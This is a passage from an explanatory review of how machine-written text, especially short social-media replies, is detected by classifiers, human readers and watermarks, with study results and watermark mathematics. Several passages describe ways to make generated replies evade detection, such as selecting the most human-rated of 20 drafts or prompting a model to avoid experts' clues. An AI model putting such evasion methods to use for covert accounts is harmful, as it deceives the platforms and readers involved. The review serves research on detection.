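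*SOGPTSpotter* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that bans machine-written answers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a reference answer to each question, and the researchers trained a network to place other ChatGPT answers close to the reference and human answers far from it. The detector classified 97.7% of answers correctly, compared with 95.9% for a RoBERTa classifier that used only the answer.

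Some of that difference came from the network's ability to process longer texts. A closer comparison uses BERT, an older language model, in both detectors. BERT was right 94.6% of the time alone and 96.3% with the reference answer, which means it classified about 21 more of the 1,200 test answers correctly. The prompt for the reference also asked for a formal and thorough answer, even if that made it verbose. The reference therefore reflected a chatbot's general style as well as its likely answer to that question.

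The method struggled with short ChatGPT answers that closely resembled human writing. In a trial on the live site, moderators removed 47 posts it had flagged, but their decisions aren't independent proof of who wrote the posts.

#### Which model, and how much of the conversation?

A reference answer is useful only if it resembles what the suspect model would have written. In *Semantic Variability of LLM-Generated Replies Across LLMs*, Hao (2026) found that replies from the same model were more alike than replies from different models. Hao took 61 messages from online chats in which pairs of people solved science problems, and had four OpenAI models write 100 replies to each. When the models had the preceding conversation, the average cosine similarity was 0.72 to 0.80 between replies from the same model and 0.48 to 0.60 between replies from different models. All four models' replies were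 unlike what the human partner had written.

A model's answers to the same message cluster together, which supports the idea of detecting AI replies by comparing them with generated references. But a detector loses much of the signal if it generates those references with the wrong model. It also needs the right amount of context. For a typical message, replies that a model wrote with the conversation had a similarity of only about 0.40 to 0.45 to those it wrote without it. A reference that answers only the last comment may therefore not closely resemble the replies of a bot that saw the whole thread. All the models in the experiment had the same instructions, and replies from a bot with a persona or a political stance could differ even more.

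Other methods examine how a reply relates to the message before it. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), the second message in a Reddit discussion had an average distance in meaning of 0.690 from the opening message, compared with 0.283 in conversations between language models. A reply that is unusually close in meaning to the message it answers could therefore be a sign that AI wrote it. However, these models were talking to each other, and a bot told to imitate a Reddit user might behave differently.

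Machine replies can also be too loosely connected to the original post. *Interaction Theater* (2026) compared about 50,000 comments by AI agents with the posts they answered, and the median comment shared no content words with its post. Many short comments were generic approval, such as "This is what unity looks like!" But people write generic comments too, and a human "Congratulations!" may share no words with the announcement above it. A weak connection is useful evidence of AI writing only if it is rarer among human replies of the same length.

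When the earlier message is unavailable, a detector can try a generic substitute. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Response, Always a Response*, put the same sentence before every text, describing it as an AI assistant's response to a user. Their detector, EchoPrompt, calculates

score = average of [log P_chat(token | added sentence, earlier tokens) − log P_base(token | earlier tokens)].

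P_chat comes from a model trained to follow instructions, and P_base from the same model before that training. Subtracting the second term removes much of the effect of ordinary predictable wording. EchoPrompt's average AUC was 0.956. The best earlier statistical method in the test, which also compares a base model with its instruction-trained version, averaged 0.949. At a false-positive rate of 1%, EchoPrompt caught 82% of machine texts and the earlier method caught 73%. This suggests that machine text keeps some traces of having answered a prompt, which can be detected without the prompt, but the method can't show whether a comment fits a particular thread.

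A conversation can also provide more text by the same speaker. *SPADE* (2025) tested detectors on customer-service dialogues in which a chatbot played the customer, and detection improved as the number of customer messages rose from one to four. That gain comes at least partly from having more text, so it provides little evidence of how useful the other speaker's messages are.

### Imitated replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit

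The detectors for reviews and technical answers were given fairly long texts. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, write one-sentence replies to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum. The models imitated particular users, or groups of similar accounts on Bluesky, using descriptions that ChatGPT had written from their earlier replies.

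For each model and platform, the researchers trained a BERT classifier on equal numbers of human and machine replies. With only the user descriptions in the prompts, its accuracy never fell below 85%. They then tried to make the replies harder to detect:

- Ten examples of the user's earlier replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points.
- Relevant earlier posts by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10 points.
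- Further training of the model on the platform's messages had mixed effects and made some models easier to detect.
- Generating 20 replies and keeping the one that a separate classifier rated most human typically lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points.

After these steps, the classifier still identified 70% to 80% of replies correctly. The figures The Decoder reported come from this study, so they are not separate evidence. Dawkins and colleagues' trained classifier reached similar accuracy on tweets by adapted GPT-4o. Both classifiers had trained on labelled examples from the generator whose text they were meant to detect.

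Replies on X were the hardest to detect and those on Reddit the easiest. Before the optimisation, useful clues on X included the numbers of hashtags and emoji. Afterwards, average word length became the most important clue on all three platforms. The models had become better at copying a platform's visible habits than its tone. A measure of toxic language remained useful, becoming more important on X and Reddit, and differences in positive or negative emotion persisted.

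Two features of the experiment may have made detection easier. The models were instructed to write one sentence, while people could write as much as they liked, and word count was an important clue on Bluesky and Reddit. The human replies in the classifier's data also came from different conversations than the machine replies, so topic differences could have helped the classifier.

Eight of the nine models tested had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and the ninth had 70 billion. All date from 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The largest model was no better at passing as human than the smaller ones, and models trained to follow instructions generally did worse than those without that training. So a more capable model won't necessarily write more convincing replies, but these results can't establish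 how well current models would pass as human.

#### Sounding human and saying the right thing

Pagan and colleagues argue that there is a trade-off between making a machine reply sound human and matching what the user would have said. They measured the match by the cosine similarity between the machine reply and the user's real reply to the same message. As the prompts made replies harder to detect, the median similarity fell from 0.18 to 0.16 on X and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit.

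The selection experiment suggests that the conflict between sounding human and matching the user's real reply is weak. Choosing the most human-sounding of 20 replies gave a median similarity to the real reply of 0.17 on X and 0.19 on Reddit, almost the same as without any selection. Choosing the reply closest to the real one raised the medians to 0.32 and 0.36. The two methods picked the same reply 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. If the two goals strongly conflicted, the methods should have agreed less often than chance. The two qualities seem nearly independent, and a single reply rarely combines them.

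Similarity to one real reply is also a demanding standard, because the same person could have answered in many ways. This standard matters to social scientists who want to simulate a particular person's opinions. Someone running a fake account needs only a plausible reply that makes the intended point.

### What the imitated user's history adds

Trokhymovych and colleagues give a larger and more recent set of message-level results. They collected 73,521 messages by 6,326 users of Reddit and Telegram, and had two open models write a message at the same place in each thread. They gave the models the current thread and a description of the user and, in one condition, the five most similar threads in which that user had taken part. They instructed the models to match the length of the real message, and used different users for training and testing. The detectors received only the message.

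The best detector was a trained classifier based on a multilingual version of RoBERTa. Its AUC rose from 0.92 on the shortest messages to 0.99 on the longest, a smaller gain than Binoculars had.

Giving the generator the user's similar past threads lowered this detector's AUC from 0.986 to 0.953. This means the share of human–machine pairs that it ranked in the wrong order more than tripled, from 1.4% to 4.7%. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the share of machine messages caught at a 1% false-positive rate would fall from about 78% to about 52%. The AUC of a classifier that used only handcrafted linguistic features fell further, from 0.901 to 0.817.

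The generator had the current thread in both conditions, which the paper calls "with context" and "without context". The difference between them therefore measures the benefit of knowing how the user had behaved in similar discussions, not the effect of being a reply. Pagan and colleagues found the same kind of benefit from a user's earlier replies and posts. Length may also explain part of the drop, since messages averaged 130 characters with the past threads and 143 without them.

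An experiment on how being a reply affects detection would need standalone posts and replies by the same people, matched for length and topic. It would then compare detectors' performance with and without the earlier message. Neither study did this.

#### Do platforms differ?

Reddit is the only platform the two studies share, and it was the easier one for the best detector in each. The studies still seem to disagree about platforms, since Pagan and colleagues found clear differences, while Trokhymovych and colleagues reported no substantial difference between Reddit and Telegram. However, the best detector in the latter study had an AUC of 0.980 on Reddit and 0.954 on Telegram. That gap is noticeable so near the top of the scale, because it means the detector wrongly ranked more than twice the share of pairs on Telegram.

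Length probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest that Reddit messages were easier to classify because they tend to be longer. In that study, the generated messages matched the length of the real ones. Pagan and colleagues asked for one sentence on every platform, which would stand out more among long Reddit comments than among short posts on X.

The ranking of platforms from easy to hard also depends on the detector. Binoculars did slightly worse on Reddit (AUC 0.655) than on Telegram (0.679), while the trained classifier did better on Reddit.

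The studies also suggest different conclusions about model size. In the newer one, the best detector had an AUC of 0.978 on messages by Gemma, the smaller model, and 0.961 on those by Qwen, which has 235 billion parameters. Binoculars scored 0.727 and 0.607. Gemma and Qwen come from different developers, so size may not be the cause, but the result is another reason not to assume that the small models in the older study imitate human writing as well as the best available models do.

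### Why do scans find so few machine-written replies?

In July 2026, the chief executive of Pangram, which sells an AI detector, reported on about a million items its users had read on LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) found that Pangram flagged 11.6% of top-level Reddit posts as AI-written but classified 98.1% of Reddit replies as human. Longer texts were more likely to be flagged on most platforms, but among Reddit texts of similar length, top-level posts were still 5.25 times as likely as replies to be classified as AI-written.

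The scan may have found little machine text in Reddit replies because they contain little, or because the detector misses most of it. Spero favours the first explanation and credits Reddit's spam policy with removing accounts that post automated replies. The scan can't test that explanation because it provides only the detector's results, with no independent record of who wrote the texts.

Some evidence suggests that machine text really is less common in replies than in posts. If it were equally common in the scanned replies and posts, Pangram would have to catch no more than about one machine-written reply in six. That would be surprising for text in a model's default style, because Pangram missed few of even the shortest machine-written reviews and blog passages that Jabarian and Imas tested. On LinkedIn, Pangram flagged comments slightly more often than top-level posts of similar length,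 which also makes a general failure on replies less likely.

But a model adapted to the platform could produce such a high miss rate. GPTZero did no better than guessing on tweets from an adapted GPT-4o in the study by Dawkins and colleagues, and people who run covert operations through replies have good reason to use such a model. People who openly use an AI writing tool on LinkedIn have much less reason to disguise the result. A detector could therefore work well on LinkedIn comments and still miss covert replies on Reddit.

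Pangram also scanned only items longer than 50 words, so the 98.1% figure provides no evidence about the one-sentence replies that Pagan and colleagues studied.

*Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026), published by GPTZero in December, reports a larger scan. The company's browser extension flagged 18% of the social media posts it checked from July to October. The share was 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X, and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube. The share reached 38% for posts of 1,000 to 2,000 characters. According to GPTZero's help page, the extension scans comments as well as posts, but these figures don't separate the two.

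The Reddit figure is close to Pangram's share of 4.4% for posts and replies combined. This agreement makes it less likely that one company's detector is faulty, but both detectors could still miss the same adapted text.

Both scans come from companies that sell the detectors they used and benefit from public concern about machine text. The samples also reflect what users of an AI-detection extension read, and Pangram's included only users who agreed to share their results. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* covered the Pangram scan and disclosed that the company had formerly advertised with the outlet.

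*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an academic study of 982,440 Reddit comments, found a similarly low rate. The share flagged by the study's own detector, OSM-Det, rose from 1.31% in January 2022 to 2.45% in July 2024. But OSM-Det also flagged 1.70% of human Reddit texts in a separate test, so most of the flags could have been false. Corrected for that false-positive rate, the July 2024 share would be about 0.8% if OSM-Det caught 98% of machine comments, and about 4% if it caught only 20%. The same correction gives a negative share for January 2022, which shows that the false-positive rate wasn't the same in the test texts and the comments.

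A better check would add machine-written replies to a sample of human ones. The added replies would come from both default and adapted models and match the lengths of real comments. The share of them that a detector caught would show how far to trust the low rates it reports.

The same study's Quora results are a strong reason not to treat all replies alike. The share of Quora answers flagged as AI-written rose from 2.06% in January 2022 to 38.95% in October 2024. OSM-Det's false-positive rate there was only 1.36%, so false alarms can't explain the increase. Quora answers are replies to other users' questions, but they are often long and explanatory, much like a chatbot's usual output.

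## What human readers can detect

Readers can notice things that detection software may miss, such as a news article whose experts all sound alike or a restaurant review that never mentions a dish. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine texts in nine languages with the help of native speakers. The human texts had more exact names, dates and figures, reflected local culture and religion better, and varied more in length, structure and mood.

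Readers also share mistaken beliefs about machine writing. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) describes experiments with profiles from a dating site, Airbnb and a marketplace for freelancers. Participants tended to agree on which profiles a person had written, but they were right only 50–52% of the time, with no meaningful difference between the platforms. They took first-person pronouns, mentions of family, correct grammar and a conversational tone as signs of a human writer, all of which a language model can easily produce. Jeff Hancock, one of the researchers, warns that developers could tune a model to fit these beliefs, so that its text seems more human than human writing.

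### Bias towards one answer

Readers differ in how much evidence they need before they call a text machine-written, and this difference can't be seen from overall accuracy alone. If half the texts in a test are human-written, a reader who labels every text "human" gets half of them right, and a reader who guesses at random does about as well. But the guesser also labels about half of the human-written texts as machine-written, a mistake the first reader never makes.

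The bias can vary even within one person. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a single annotator judged 900 Arabic tweets in four dialects. In Egyptian Arabic, the annotator recognised 52% of the human tweets and 56% of the machine ones, which is close to unbiased guessing. In Gulf Arabic, the annotator recognised 81% of the human tweets but only 29% of the machine ones, labelling more than 70% of each kind as human.

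Expectations can also shift the bias. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (2026) followed a Reddit community that judges whether images and videos are real. Its collective verdicts were right 72% of the time, but the community tended to call real media AI-generated, and this bias grew over the year as members became more suspicious. A detector's operator can correct such a drift by recalibrating on human text, but resetting a reader's threshold is much harder.

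### Single texts, pairs and unprompted suspicion

Experiments ask readers to do different things, and the results aren't interchangeable. Suppose each text gives a reader an impression of how machine-like it is, and these impressions follow bell curves of equal width, with machine texts averaging one standard deviation higher than human texts. If the reader judges single texts and uses the best possible threshold for calling a text machine-written, they are right 69% of the time. If they are reluctant to accuse anyone and set the threshold one standard deviation higher, they catch 31% of machine texts and wrongly flag 7% of human texts, and their accuracy falls to 62%.

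Choosing between one human and one machine text is easier because the reader compares two impressions and needs no threshold. The reader in this example would choose correctly 76% of the time. When texts are paired at random, this percentage measures the same thing as a detector's AUC.

Judges asked to pick the human text from a pair must also give an answer when neither is fully human. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot's help and warned some of them that a detection tool would check the result. Most submissions were nearly word-for-word copies of the chatbot's output. When judges chose the "human" text from pairs of these pieces, they picked the warned writer's text 54% of the time. Tabach's statistical test rules out guessing, but it treats all 1,999 choices as independent although they concern only 41 texts, so a few appealing texts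 could explain the result.

Adding more possible answers makes the task harder. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, readers had to distinguish five degrees of AI involvement, from purely human-written to purely machine-written. They were right 19% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

Readers who haven't been told that a text may be machine-written must first think of the possibility themselves. A systematic review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), includes a small experiment in which women conversed with a partner who could be a person or a chatbot. They identified their partner correctly 85% of the time when the researchers told them about the chatbot beforehand, and 52% of the time without the warning.

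Some readers suspect AI writing without being prompted to look for it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers. An AI model classified 38 of the reviews (4.4%) as alleging that AI had written the book, though two of these made no such claim. The share of reviews classified this way was below 6% in every category except books about generative AI, where it was 35% and all 13 accusations concerned three titles.

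Two reviewers were certainly wrong to suspect AI in books from 2018 and 2019, which came out before ChatGPT existed. Of the 36 accusations, seven gave no evidence, eight relied mainly on prose style and seven on shallow content. A few cited something more concrete, such as AI-generated pictures or an author who didn't seem to exist. Dibia didn't know who had really written most of the books, so the study can't show how many machine-written books drew no accusation.

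### Accuracy across kinds of text

Ramos searched the academic database Scopus for studies from 2025 and 2026, screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 results and included 30. These studies covered text, images and voices and gave 34 estimates of accuracy, 24 of them for text. Only two of the 24 were clearly above 50%, one for stories in Hungarian and the other for women who knew they might be talking to a chatbot.

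The table gives a selection of the text results.

| Text | Judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 60 trainee teachers | 50% |
| Restaurant reviews | 151 consumers | 53% |
| Surgery manuscripts of about 2,500 words | 20 surgeons | 54% |
| Medical school personal statements | 17 admissions readers | 56% |
| Stories in Hungarian | 576 readers | 66% |
| Radiology reports | 5 medical professionals | 78% |
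| Conversation, participants forewarned | 21 women | 85% |
| Physical therapy personal statements | 2 admissions raters | 97% and 99% |

The count of two understates what some readers can do, because Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of judges and ignored how many texts each had judged. By this method, two judges who never made a mistake would have a plausible range of 34% to 100%, which includes guessing. The two physical therapy raters therefore don't count as clearly better than chance, although a score of 97% requires a few dozen statements, and nobody is right that often by luck over so many. The method is reasonable for estimating how well people in general can detect machine text, since two raters are weak evidence about everyone else, but it is a poor way to find out whether anyone can detect it.

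Knowing the genre may help, but it isn't enough. The surgeons and the medical school readers judged familiar kinds of text and did little better than chance. The studies used different models, prompts and tasks. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* argues that experiments on human detection differ in almost every respect, so explanations for their conflicting results are largely guesswork.

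#### News

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people to rate fragments of news on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The machine fragments came from six models, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o. Average ratings for human and machine fragments did not differ significantly, and no model stood out as easier to recognise. The researchers conclude that people cannot reliably tell the two apart.

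That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. About 98% of the fragments in the collection were machine-written, so the comparison depends on the few human ones. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. If every participant had rated at least five fragments, as the paper reports, there would be at least 5,270 judgments, but it analyses 2,318.

People who reported more familiarity with fake news were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.35. But nearly every fragment was machine-written, so anyone inclined to answer "machine" would score well, which makes it hard to tell whether these people were more skilled or just more suspicious. Loth and colleagues also found that one group of participants distrusted most fragments and another trusted most of them, regardless of origin.

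In an earlier study, *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) tested how well people could tell texts by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, from human writing. Accuracy was 57% for news and 78% for social media comments, according to a summary by Wang and colleagues. The gap likely exists because a chatbot's default style stands out more among casual comments than among edited articles. Participants who did well on a test of abstract reasoning were better at telling the texts apart, while heavy users of social media more often mistook machine text for human.

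#### Theses and poetry

In an experiment by Fiedler and Döpke that Ramos includes, 63 university lecturers judged excerpts in the style of German theses. They recognised 57% of the machine-written excerpts and 64% of the human ones. They did better than guessing, but wrongly flagged 36% of the human excerpts. If one excerpt in ten were machine-written, only about 15% of their flags would be right.

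Readers' taste can mislead them about whether a person or a machine wrote a poem. Dibia cites an experiment in which people identified the origin of poems correctly 46.6% of the time and rated the machine poems higher for rhythm and beauty. If readers prefer the machine poems but assume that people wrote the better ones, they will do worse than chance.

Expert poets may do better, but there is very little evidence. Ramos includes a case study in which two poetry critics both identified the machine-written poem, but two people guessing between two poems would both be right a quarter of the time.

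### Readers who often write with AI

Some readers do far better than these averages suggest. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) first had five people judge 60 nonfiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half from the same headlines. Four of the readers never used AI or used it only for tasks other than writing. On average, they labeled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The fifth reader, who edited AI text every day, made almost no mistakes.

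The researchers then looked for more readers like the fifth. They recruited ten people who often used AI and had worked as writers or editors, and gave them a short test of the hardest articles. Five passed, and four of those classified at least 90% of the full set correctly. These four and the original reader became the expert group, which on average caught 93% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones.

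Six of the ten frequent users did not qualify, so the study shows that some people with this background are excellent detectors, which is a narrower claim than the one in its title. Selection can't explain the later results, however, because the five experts then judged 240 new articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. Some of the machine articles were by other models, and some had been paraphrased. For the last batch, the researchers gave OpenAI's o1-pro a list of the experts' own clues and told it to avoid them.

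Individual experts were less reliable than the vote. One caught only 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones, mainly because this reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch that included Claude's.

The vote worked well partly because the experts looked for different things. One noticed that the models kept inventing people called Emily or Sarah, while another checked whether quotations sounded natural. Word choice was the most common clue, appearing in 53% of the explanations, followed by sentence structure in 36%.

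Experts can explain their verdicts, which most detection software can't do, but language models are catching up. Russell and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the experts' list of clues, and its best configuration caught 78% of the machine-written articles overall but only 3% of the disguised ones. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues found in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) that newer models didn't need the list. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, as many as Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. It also gave reasons and quoted passages to support them. The texts averaged 751 words, so these results are weak evidence about short replies.

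### Does expertise carry over to short or casual text?

Russell and colleagues studied articles whose average length was between 625 and 816 words in every batch, and they make no claim about social media posts. Longer texts have more chances to contain the clues. Suppose, for illustration, that words a model overuses appear about once every 150 words. An 800-word article would then contain at least one such word more than 99% of the time, but a 30-word reply only about 18% of the time. A short reply also has no closing paragraph, and rarely any quotations, for readers to judge.

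The best available test is the study by Wang and colleagues, whose 19 annotators were all researchers or practitioners in language technology who knew machine text well. Their average accuracy across all languages and kinds of text was 87.6%. The annotator of the Arabic tweets, however, was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 93% and 100% in the two tests of Arabic news. (The paper lists one annotator for each of these tests but doesn't make clear whether it was the same person.)

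The annotators saw the news articles in pairs but the tweets one at a time. Under the bell-curve model described earlier, 93% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 85% on single texts, so the change of task explains only a small part of the drop to 50%. The researchers attribute the difficulty to the tweets being short and written in a variety of dialects.

Experts can also fail on formal writing. The annotator of Vietnamese Wikipedia articles was right 50.7% of the time, even when choosing between two texts. Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because it is common in their training data.

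A pilot test by Russell and colleagues suggests the opposite. Their first five readers also judged stories from a Reddit writing forum alongside GPT-4o's versions. The four non-experts identified 62.5% of the machine stories, and the average for all five was 69.3%, which implies that the one expert identified about 29 of 30. But nobody had told the model to write like a Reddit user, and only the human stories contained abbreviations, swearing and words in capitals.

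These two results are compatible, because a casual setting makes a model's default style more obvious but gives readers little help once the model writes like everyone else. Dawkins and colleagues found this pattern among ordinary readers, who were less accurate on adapted tweets than on default ones. It is unknown whether adapted text would also mislead expert readers, though one expert's trust in slang and contractions suggests that it would mislead at least some. A good test would give a screened group of experts single replies of about 30 words, written by people and by an adapted model, and report their false alarms separately.

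Results for heavy social media users suggest that spending more time online isn't enough to make people good at detecting AI-written text. Brief instruction also has little effect. Dibia cites earlier research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%, although the machine texts came from GPT-3, a 2020 model.

Very short messages are also hard to classify outside social media. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, people in a weight-loss study recognised 50% of the machine-written messages and 62.5% of the human ones. But people can sometimes recognise short AI-written text. In *A moral Turing test*, people recognised a language model's moral judgments at above-chance rates, even after researchers had tried to make the judgments sound human.

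### Reddit threads in the Collective Turing Test

*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) examined whole discussions. The researchers took Reddit threads from December 2023 and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, write a replacement for every comment. The machine threads kept the original reply structure and roughly the original length of each comment. Participants saw a post with the two threads side by side, with identical usernames and profile pictures, and tried to identify the one that people had written.

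The 203 participants made 1,205 choices between a human thread and a machine thread, and 61% of those choices were correct. They did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama (56%). Under the bell-curve model, 61% accuracy in choosing between two threads corresponds to about 58% accuracy in judging single threads. Participants also knew that one of the two threads was machine-written, which people reading Reddit are not told.

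The threads had 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments. The researchers found no significant linear effect of length (p = 0.36), although they had expected longer threads to be easier. Only threads of eight comments were significantly easier than single comments. At 16 comments, accuracy was close to guessing again.

The peak at eight may be a fluke, because it was one of five comparisons. With only about 200 choices at each length, the difference between any two lengths has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. A modest benefit from longer threads could therefore have gone unnoticed.

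The researchers also asked participants how they had recognised the machine threads, and analysed the answers of 58 people who had been right at least 80% of the time. Nearly half of the answers (49%) mentioned text that was too formal or polished, 21% a lack of typos and slang, 19% too much agreement or too little personality, and 16% excessive explanation. Fourteen percent mentioned the length of the comments, although the models had been told to match it.

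These clues are plausible, but the 58 people may not have been unusually skilled. Most participants judged six pairs, so they needed at least five correct choices to reach 80%. If everyone had the same 61% chance of being right each time, about 51 of the 203 would reach 80% by chance.

### Why more text doesn't reliably help people

A longer text helps a statistical detector, which uses every token, but a reader may settle on an answer after one striking phrase and skim the rest. The Collective Turing Test suggests that very long threads make it harder to stay focused. Loth and colleagues saw a similar pattern over a whole session. Accuracy improved during the first 15 to 20 fragments and declined after about 30, as participants increasingly answered "fake".

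More text also helps only if the reader interprets it correctly. Suppose a reader finds 11 independent clues in a text and goes with the majority. If each clue is right 55% of the time, the reader will be right 63% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the reader will be right 37% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single clue. A reader who believes that family anecdotes prove a human author will become more confident with each one, even if an AI wrote them.

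This may be why the surgeons in Ramos's review were right only 54% of the time about manuscripts of 2,500 words, while Russell and colleagues' experts, as a group, were almost never wrong about articles a third as long. The experts had learned which words and habits are typical of language models, so a longer text gave them more chances to find one. None of these studies gave the same readers the same texts cut to different lengths, as Gehring and Paaßen did with software, so none measured how quickly an expert's accuracy falls as a text gets shorter.

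## Watermarks in short and predictable text

Human readers and ordinary detectors rely on unintended differences between a model's writing and human writing, and a model adapted to a platform produces fewer of them. A watermark is a difference that the model's operator adds deliberately, by using a secret key to steer some of the model's word choices. Like other detectors, a watermark test needs enough tokens, but the model must also have had several plausible options for many of them.

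### How a green list marks a text

The best-known method is the green-list watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *WaterSearch*, describe what happens each time the model writes a token:

1. A program combines the key with the preceding tokens to produce a number, called the seed.
2. The seed divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a share g of all tokens, often half.
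3. The program adds a fixed bonus to the model's score for every green token.
4. The model chooses a token using the adjusted scores, and the process starts again with a new seed and new lists.

A bonus of 2 multiplies the weight of each green token by about 7.4. If the green tokens had half the probability, their share rises to 88%. But if a single red token had 99% of the probability, the green tokens' share rises only from 1% to 7%, and the model still writes the red token about 93% of the time.

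To test a text, someone with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. This requires neither the model nor the original prompt. In text written without the key, each token has a chance g of being green. For G green tokens among T, the test statistic is

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the expected number, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in unmarked text.

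Suppose g is 0.5 and the watermark makes 70% of the tokens green. The expected z is then 0.4√T, which reaches 4 at 100 tokens. If the text is so predictable that only 55% of tokens are green, the surplus over 50% is a quarter as large. The expected z is then 0.1√T, which reaches 4 at 1,600 tokens, sixteen times the length.

Even at those lengths, a test with a threshold of 4 catches only about half the watermarked texts, because the actual number of green tokens is below its expected value about half the time. Catching 90% takes about 167 tokens when 70% of them are green, and about 2,780 when 55% are.

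Only about one unmarked text in 30,000 exceeds a threshold of 4. If the tester accepts 1% false positives, the threshold falls to 2.33, and the expected z reaches it at 34 tokens in the first case and 541 in the second.

A major advantage of watermark tests over ordinary detectors is that their false-positive rate shouldn't depend on genre, style or the writer's background. People who don't know the key should use green tokens at the same rate whether they are writing poems, tax advice or essays in a second language. The formula already accounts for length. Repeated phrases are an exception, because the same preceding tokens produce the same lists each time, so a careful tester counts each repeated phrase only once.

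### How SynthID-Text differs

The green-list bonus changes how often the model uses each token. In *TTMARK*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) study what they call distortion-free watermarks, which leave the probability of every token unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. One example is Google's SynthID-Text, which chooses tokens through a kind of tournament.

In the simplest version, the key and the preceding tokens give every token in the vocabulary a value of 0 or 1. The program draws two candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities and keeps the one with the higher value, or picks one at random if the values are equal.

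Suppose the model is equally likely to write "big" or "large", and the key assigns "big" a 1 and "large" a 0. The model draws two candidates and keeps the one with the higher number, so it writes "large" only when both candidates are "large", which happens 25% of the time. It writes "big" the other 75% of the time. Other keys favour "large" just as often, so across all keys each word still appears half the time.

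The tester recalculates the values and checks whether there are more 1s than chance would produce. In this example, the chosen word has the value 1 in 62.5% of cases on average, compared with 50% in unmarked text. If the model is 99% sure of "big", the figure drops to 50.5%, because both candidates are nearly always the same word. The full scheme strengthens the signal by running several rounds with separate values, but more rounds can't help when all the candidates are identical.

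### Why every watermark needs entropy

Watermarks depend on entropy because a key can only influence a choice that the model actually has. Chen and colleagues prove a limit for distortion-free watermarks whose test doesn't use the model's probabilities. If unmarked tokens have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

expected score of a marked token ≤ Σ √(P(x) − P(x)²),

where P(x) is the model's probability for token x. With two equally likely tokens, the limit is 1. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, it is about 0.2, and if the next token is certain, it is 0. An expected z of 4 therefore takes at least 16 tokens of the first kind, or about 400 of the second.

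He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, derive a limit for whole texts. Suppose the false-positive rate must stay below α for any human writer, including one who always writes the same sentence. The test can then flag that sentence under at most a share α of all keys. If the model writes it with probability Q, the chance that the model both writes it and has it flagged can't exceed Q or α, whichever is smaller. For a distortion-free watermark, adding up what remains gives

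lowest possible miss rate = Σ max(Q(x) − α, 0),

where the sum runs over all texts x the model could write.

If a model gives the same answer to a factual question 90% of the time, a test with a 1% false positive rate must miss at least 89% of the model's answers. The limit can also matter for short replies that seem to leave plenty of choice. If a model has 1,000 equally likely replies to a comment, the formula allows a test with a 1% false positive rate to miss none of them, but any test with a 0.001% rate must miss at least 99%.

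Changing the model's probabilities can improve detection, but the size of the change limits the improvement. According to He and colleagues, a watermark that shifts the distribution of texts by a total variation distance of 0.05 can lower the minimum miss rate by at most 5 percentage points.

*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) presents a theoretical construction for watermarks that nobody can feasibly detect without the key, and that remain detectable with it after many of the tokens have changed. Earlier schemes of this kind needed many tokens to have an amount of entropy that grows with the size of the vocabulary. The new one needs only one bit of entropy per token, equivalent to a coin toss between two words, in a fixed share of the tokens. Under a standard type of cryptographic assumption, it tolerates random replacement of almost half of the tokens.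 But the guarantee applies to sufficiently long texts, so it doesn't show that a one-sentence reply can be watermarked.

#### Settings and quality

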